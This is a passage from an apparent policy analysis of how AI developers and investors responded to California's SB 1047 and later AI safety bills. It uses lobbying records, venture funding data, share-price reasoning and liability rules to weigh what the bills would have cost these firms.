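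Eight organisations, including Engine and Chamber of Progress, accepted in a joint letter published by NetChoice (2024) that the bill's supporters had acted in good faith. But they wrote that the amendments "cannot alter the bill's fundamental problem", which was that it regulated the development of models instead of their misuse. No amendment could have fixed that without making SB 1047 a different bill. The organisations also complained that the legislature had reduced CalCompute, a public computing cluster, to a feasibility study. The July text had provided for consultants to create the cluster, while the final text required only a plan. Engine had supported the cluster, so the amendments removed a benefit for it as well as some costs.

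Meta had the strongest financial reason to keep objecting. The new standard gave it a better defence in court, but the amendments left in place most of its largest cost, the liability for released copies. Meta declined to discuss the changes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024). When the legislature passed the bill, Meta repeated that the bill would stifle AI development and break with the state's tradition of open-source innovation, CalMatters (2024) reported.

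That explanation works less well for Google, which keeps its leading models on its own servers. CalMatters still listed Google among the opponents after the final vote, and The Verge reported that a Google spokesperson thanked Newsom for the veto. The same article reports that some of the companies the bill covered "muted their criticism" after the amendments, so opposition may have softened more than the public statements suggest.

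OpenAI responded to the amended bill in a letter of 21 August. It did not mention the division that the legislature had just removed. Its main demand was for federal regulation, which no change to a state bill could have satisfied. Wiener was nearly right when he replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision", as Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reported.

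Anthropic wrote to Newsom on the same day. Anthropic and OpenAI both hosted their own models, would very probably have trained models covered by the bill, and already had voluntary safety frameworks similar to the protocols in it. The amendments would have saved them similar amounts, so the cost of complying cannot explain much of why OpenAI opposed the bill while Anthropic thought its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

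The bill's political opponents did not soften their position either, although the bill would not have cost them anything. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), both Democratic members of Congress, wrote to the Speaker of the Assembly on 19 August that recent amendments had made "great improvements". They praised the new public reporting requirements and supported the whistleblower protections. But they still thought that the science of testing was too immature for such a law, and that the bill would push developers to stop releasing open models. Both represented parts of Silicon Valley, so some of their constituents had money at stake, but they discussed the amendments in far more detail than CalChamber and NVCA did in their letters.

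### Musk's endorsement

Elon Musk supported the bill on 26 August, a week after the amended text appeared. He cited the "risk to the public" and wrote that he had advocated regulating AI for more than twenty years, according to Fortune (2024). His company xAI was one of the developers most likely to be covered by the bill.

Andreessen Horowitz also owned shares in xAI. Any penalty or audit that xAI paid for would have cost both the firm and Musk money, and Musk, who controlled the company, presumably had the larger share. The direct cost to xAI does not predict which side its owners took, since the firm fought the bill and Musk endorsed it. The firm's investments in about a hundred other AI companies may explain the disagreement.

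### Why opponents might not have moved

Some opponents may have changed their minds without saying so, because a company that has publicly called a bill a disaster loses credibility if it reverses its position within two weeks. Others may have judged the amendments too quickly. On 16 August, when Anthropic was still waiting to read the new wording, the Los Angeles Times quoted Russell Wald of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI calling the amendments "more about optics than substance". Casado's comment also appears to date from before the amended text came out.

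A veto began to look more likely over the same weeks. Eight Democratic members of Congress from California asked Newsom to veto the bill the day Wiener announced the amendments, and Pelosi opposed it soon afterwards. On 17 September, Newsom expressed concern about the bill's "outsized impact" and a chilling effect on open source, according to Covington & Burling. Tan wrote his letter nine days later. Opponents who expected a veto had little to gain by softening their position, even if the amendments had removed most of what they disliked.

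Opponents could also reasonably prefer no bill to an improved one. Suppose a developer expects SB 1047 to cost it $5 million a year, and amendments reduce that to $2 million. If the company sees no benefit in the bill, it will still want a veto. Once the legislature had passed the final text on 29 August, Newsom could only sign or reject it, so opponents could no longer ask for a compromise. The lower cost should have given the company less reason to lobby for a veto, but readers can't tell from a letter asking for one whether the bill would cost its author $5 million or $2 million.

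## Lobbying, investment and later bills as evidence of what mattered

A company's spending on lobbyists might give a better idea of what it stood to lose than a letter asking for a veto, which costs almost nothing to write. California requires organisations that employ lobbyists to report their total spending every quarter, but not how much they spent on each bill, so even the largest totals are hard to interpret.

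### Google's record quarter

Google reported spending more than $10.7 million from July to September 2024, the quarter in which the legislature passed SB 1047 and Newsom vetoed it. CalMatters found that this was the most any organisation had spent in one quarter in a decade. Google had averaged about $261,000 a quarter in the first half of the year, according to LAist's *Why no one spent more than Google to lobby California officials*.

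Almost none of the increase can be tied to SB 1047. Google gave $9.75 million of the total, with $7 million going to a trade association for computer and communications companies and the rest to the California Taxpayers Association. The two groups spent nearly all of it on media consultants and advertising against two bills that would have made large technology platforms pay for journalism. One bill could have cost Google tens of millions of dollars a year or more. The other would have raised $500 million a year from the major platforms, by its author's estimate. Both bills died after Google agreed to help fund local newsrooms.

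Excluding those two payments, Google spent about $950,000 that quarter. It reported lobbying the governor's office and several agencies, and lobbying on more than 30 bills. Wiener told LAist that Google seemed more focused on the journalism bills and that its work against SB 1047 was "not a tidal wave of activity" in the Capitol. He saw more of it online and on social media.

The table gives the most each company could have spent on lobbying against SB 1047 in the period shown. The figures for OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz come from CalMatters' *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics* (2026). Andreessen Horowitz's figure is an upper limit because the $300,000 it spent in 2025 was a record for the firm.

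| Company | Period in 2024 | Total reported | Most that could concern SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | July–September | $10.7 million | About $950,000 |
| Meta | July–September | Nearly $366,000 | Nearly $366,000 |
| OpenAI | Full year | Nearly $140,000 | Nearly $140,000 |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Full year | Less than $300,000 | Less than $300,000 |

These maximums total less than $1.8 million. The true figure was probably much lower, since Google and Meta had many other bills to lobby on.

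### What the spending implies

The lobbying sums are far smaller than most of the possible costs of SB 1047. OpenAI spent $140,000 on lobbying in the whole year, which is 1 percent of the $14 million maximum penalty for a first violation involving a model just over the compute threshold. If its main model brought in $1 billion a year, OpenAI would have earned $140,000 in about 75 minutes.

But the filings are consistent with small stakes as well as large ones, because lobbying can be worthwhile even if it only slightly improves the odds of defeating a bill. Suppose SB 1047 would have cost OpenAI only $2 million a year in audits and paperwork. Spending $140,000 on lobbying would have paid for itself within the first year if it reduced the bill's chance of becoming law by seven percentage points. For Andreessen Horowitz, the lowest earlier estimate of what its funds might lose through reduced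 access to open-weight models was $11 million. With that much at stake, a reduction of just under three percentage points would have justified spending $300,000.

Google's two campaigns allow a slightly better comparison, because the same company fought different bills in the same summer. If Google expected the journalism bills to cost it $100 million a year, it spent about a tenth of that on advertising against them. At the same rate, $950,000 would correspond to an expected cost of less than $10 million a year from SB 1047. That roughly matches the estimates of compliance costs and penalties for a company that hosts its own models.

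The comparison has a serious weakness, because Google had less need to lobby against SB 1047 itself. Only a few companies would have had to pay under the journalism bill, so Google had to organise much of the opposition to it. Many others were already fighting SB 1047, and Google could benefit from their work without paying for it. Google may also have expected Newsom to veto SB 1047.

Spending is also a poor measure of influence. *Lies and deception* reports that Andreessen Horowitz hired a close adviser of Newsom's to lobby against the bill. The adviser's access to the governor may be worth far more than the fee. According to CalMatters, California does not require lobbyists to disclose which officials they met or which bills each of them worked on.

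The number of opponents is also a poor measure of cost. More than 150 organisations and individuals took a position on SB 1047, and opponents outnumbered supporters by more than three to one, according to Pluribus News' *AI advocacy signals new tech industry lobbying chapter in California*. The bill would have covered perhaps five of the well over a hundred opponents. Landon Klein of the Future of Life Institute, which supported the bill, thought that venture firms had mobilised their networks of AI companies and that "a big part of it is dollar sign related". He may have been right about the firms' motives, but most of the companies they mobilised would have faced no direct cost under the bill.

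Another AI bill that summer, which aimed to prevent discrimination by AI systems, drew opposition from nearly 100 companies in a wide range of industries, including the drug company Pfizer, the health insurer Blue Shield of California and the dating company Bumble. KQED contrasts this with SB 1047, whose corporate opponents came mainly from the technology industry. The contrast fits the view that companies oppose bills they expect to cost them money, although trade associations such as the Chamber of Commerce spoke for many other industries in both fights.

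In 2025, when the legislature was considering SB 53, a much milder bill, some of the same companies spent more on lobbying. Meta's California lobbying reached at least $4.6 million, its highest since it started in 2010, and OpenAI's rose to more than $155,000. Legislators were also considering dozens of other AI bills, so the increase does not show that SB 53 worried these companies more than SB 1047 had. Anthropic, which endorsed SB 53 that year, reported California lobbying for the first time and spent over $200,000, more than OpenAI.

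### What share prices could have shown

If investors thought SB 1047 would cost AI companies a lot of money, share prices should have fallen when it became more likely to pass and risen after the veto. Economists test such claims with an event study, which compares a share's actual return with the return it would normally have had. The difference is the abnormal return:

Abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

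Here α is the share's usual return when the market is flat, and β is how strongly it moves with the market. Suppose α is zero and β is 1.2. If the market rises 1 percent and the share rises 2 percent on the day of a veto, the abnormal return is 0.8 percent. The researcher then checks whether 0.8 percent is unusual for that share. If the share often moves that much for no obvious reason, the result is weak evidence that the veto affected its price.

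Nobody appears to have published an event study of SB 1047. One would have been difficult to do well because OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were private and had no daily share price. Google and Meta had share prices, but AI models were only part of their businesses.

Another problem is that investors may have expected the veto. *Law on the Market?* (2015), a study of how Supreme Court decisions affect shares, explains that a price should already reflect a ruling that investors strongly expect. The same is true of a veto. If, for example, SB 1047 would have cost Google's parent company $1 billion and investors put the chance of a veto at 80 percent, the bill should have lowered the total value of the company's shares by $200 million before the veto, and the veto should have restored only that amount. The company was worth roughly $2 trillion, so the gain would have been 0.01 percent, a hundredth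 of an ordinary daily movement of 1 percent.

A simple before-and-after comparison of share prices could also have been badly misleading. Nvidia published its quarterly results on 28 August 2024, the day the Assembly passed the bill, and its shares fell by about 6 percent the next day. Anyone looking only at the legislative calendar might have blamed SB 1047 for the fall.

The lack of a visible reaction in share prices is therefore weak evidence about the bill. It could help rule out a loss of hundreds of billions of dollars for a listed company, which nobody had seriously predicted, but it could not distinguish a cost of $2 million from one of $1 billion.

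### Where venture money went

Venture funding is evidence about private companies, and the bill's opponents made predictions about it. CalChamber Alert's *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy, State Industry Leadership, Study Concludes* (2024) publicised a forecast by the consultancy Encina Advisors that substantial parts of California's AI-related industries would close or leave if the bill passed. The veto meant the forecast was never tested directly, but investors knew for most of 2024 that the bill might pass, and from January 2026 they had to invest under SB 53.

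| Year | California's share of US venture dollars | California's share of US venture deals |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 46.9% | 29.1% |
| 2024 | 54.2% | 31.7% |
| 2025 | 62% | 31.5% |

These figures, from Axios (2026), show no sign of investors avoiding California while SB 1047 was pending. The state's share of both money and deals rose in 2024. After the veto, its share of money rose again while its share of deals barely changed. The deal figures are a better guide to startups, because even an enormous investment in OpenAI counts as only one deal.

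Venture investment in California grew rapidly in dollar terms. American venture investment totalled $215.4 billion in 2024 (NVCA, 2025), so California's share was about $117 billion. California companies raised $191.2 billion in 2025 (NVCA, 2026). By 20 August 2026, less than eight months after SB 53 took effect, they had raised around $366 billion more, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI and Anthropic Fuel California's Record-Setting Investment Surge* (2026).

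OpenAI and Anthropic account for $217 billion of the 2026 total. The other California companies raised about $149 billion, an annual rate of roughly $234 billion. That is a faster rate than for all California companies in 2025, when the total included a $40 billion round for OpenAI. SB 53 covers OpenAI and very probably Anthropic, so investors were willing to put very large sums into regulated companies.

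Money was not necessarily easy for everyone to raise. The law firm Foley warned in *California's $366 Billion Venture Capital Boom* that a small group of companies and investors dominated the market. In 2025, 487 deals of at least $100 million made up two-thirds of all American venture investment. The remaining deals totalled about $105 billion, which NVCA compared to 2019 or early 2020. NVCA also estimated that about 30 percent of AI investment was circular, meaning that cloud companies invested in AI developers that then spent the money on cloud computing. Such investments are a poor measure of how independent investors feel about regulation.

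A more basic problem with comparing states is that SB 1047, at least according to Wiener, would have applied to any developer doing business in California, wherever it was based. An investor who feared the bill would have gained little by choosing a developer in Texas, so the bill could have reduced AI investment across the country without changing California's share. The general AI boom could also have hidden an effect, as it could have in 2024.

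California's largest AI developers have raised more money than ever since the state began regulating them under SB 53. This is better evidence against some opponents' warning that any state regulation would drive investment away than it is about the effect of SB 1047's liability, which SB 53 lacks. Investors might have reacted differently to that.

### SB 53 and the end of the duty of care

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it, but each developer decides what its plan contains. The law imposes no general duty to take reasonable care against disaster, and it does not make developers responsible for copies of their models that other people have modified. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) describes SB 53's measures as "evidence-generating transparency", meaning they are supposed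 to show the public and regulators what developers are doing.

The legislature weakened the bill further before passing it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) lists the changes in its September analysis. The maximum civil penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million. The annual revenue above which a developer faced the main duties rose from $100 million to $500 million. Smaller developers that passed the compute threshold still had to report serious incidents and publish a short report on each model. The legislature also dropped independent audits and removed the Attorney General's power to change which developers the bill covered.

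These changes removed most of the costs that SB 1047 would have imposed. The maximum penalty for a first violation involving Grok 4 is $1 million under SB 53, which is at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue. Under SB 1047, it would have been about $69 million. Meta no longer had to worry about a state lawsuit over modified copies of Llama, and startups had less reason to fear that Meta would stop publishing its models.

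Opposition softened with SB 53. The California Chamber of Commerce had told Newsom that SB 1047 could not be fixed, but on SB 53 it and TechNet took the position "oppose unless amended", which means they were offering to drop their opposition in return for specific changes. The Chamber of Progress still opposed the bill outright. Some of these positions may have been out of date, because the last amendments had appeared only the week before the committee's analysis.

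Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. OpenAI did not, and urged Newsom to let companies satisfy California's requirements by following federal or European ones. After he signed the bill, OpenAI welcomed it as a step towards harmony with federal rules, and Meta called it "a positive step". Meta's change fits its financial interest particularly well, since SB 53 left out the largest cost Meta had faced under SB 1047.

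Collin McCune, Andreessen Horowitz's head of government affairs, argued that SB 53 put startups at a disadvantage and that states should target harmful uses of AI, "not dictate how technologists build technology". Yet the bill's revenue threshold exempted almost every startup from the main duties. The firm's funds now faced almost no cost from penalties, audits or lost access to open models, but its argument had hardly changed. This suggests that the firm mainly objected to any regulation of model development, either on principle or because it feared that stricter laws would follow.

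### The penalty cut in New York

New York's RAISE Act provides a second test. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 allowed fines of up to $30 million (Mintz, 2025) for repeat violations and $10 million for a first violation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after negotiating changes that reduced these limits to $3 million and $1 million.

OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the version that Hochul signed, while calling for a federal law. For OpenAI this was a clear change from its position on SB 1047, but lower penalties cannot explain much of it, because a company that had raised $40 billion in a single round that year could easily have paid a $10 million fine. The amendments also brought New York's law closer to SB 53, which OpenAI already had to follow, so a second law added little work.

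According to the Revolving Door Project, a group critical of corporate influence, Andreessen Horowitz has given $50 million and Marc Andreessen another $25 million to Leading the Future, a political committee founded in 2025 to support candidates who favour light regulation of AI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also funded the committee. In November 2025 it chose Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act, as its first target in a congressional race. It kept campaigning against him after Governor Hochul cut the act's penalties.

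The firm's $50 million is more than 160 times the most it could have spent on lobbying in California in 2024. It is also far more than the funds could have lost through penalties under SB 1047, since a 5 percent shareholder's portion of the largest first-violation penalty was about $3.5 million. Spending that much makes financial sense if the firm was worried about how many future laws might affect the value of its whole portfolio. It would also make sense if the firm's partners believed that regulation would hold back AI and were rich enough to act on that belief.

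Meta made a similar choice in California. In July 2025, about two months before it welcomed the signing of SB 53, it put $20 million into a new committee to support state candidates who favoured fewer AI regulations. The company told CalMatters that it wanted to elect candidates who "support and defend the American tech industry". This spending is compatible with welcoming SB 53, because a company can accept a law that costs it little while paying to prevent more expensive ones.

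### Bills that changed liability itself

SB 53 and the RAISE Act left developers' ordinary liability for negligence in place. Some later proposals would have reduced it, so they are a more direct test of whether developers cared about being sued.

In 2026 OpenAI supported an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would have protected developers of the most expensive models from liability for very large harms, including mass deaths. The protection would have applied only to developers that published safety and transparency reports and did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly, so a developer that published the reports would not have been liable for harm caused by mere carelessness. Anthropic opposed the bill.

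OpenAI did not object to penalties or damages in its 2024 letter against SB 1047, but its support for the Illinois bill suggests that it cared about liability, since a company indifferent to liability has little reason to support a law that removes it. OpenAI presented the bill as a step towards consistent national standards, its main argument in 2024 as well, but states can have consistent reporting rules without excusing carelessness. Anthropic opposed the bill, consistent with its July 2024 request that SB 1047 hold developers responsible after a catastrophe. The two companies sold similar products and faced similar lawsuits, so their disagreement is hard to explain by cost alone.

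An early version of California's SB 813, in 2025, would have let developers submit a model to an approved private organisation for certification, which would have helped them defend themselves if the model later injured someone. The developer would have taken on a definite cost to reduce what it might have to pay in damages. If certification cost $1 million a year, it would be four times the $250,000 in expected annual damages in the earlier open-weight example. A developer would pay that much only if it thought lawsuits were more likely than the example assumes, or if it was willing to pay extra to avoid a small chance of ruin.

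The SAFE AI Act, a federal discussion draft with one Republican backer, would instead make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties and place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). OpenAI and other opponents of SB 1047 had argued that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks, so they could not use that argument against this draft. They could still object that it would leave stricter state laws in force.
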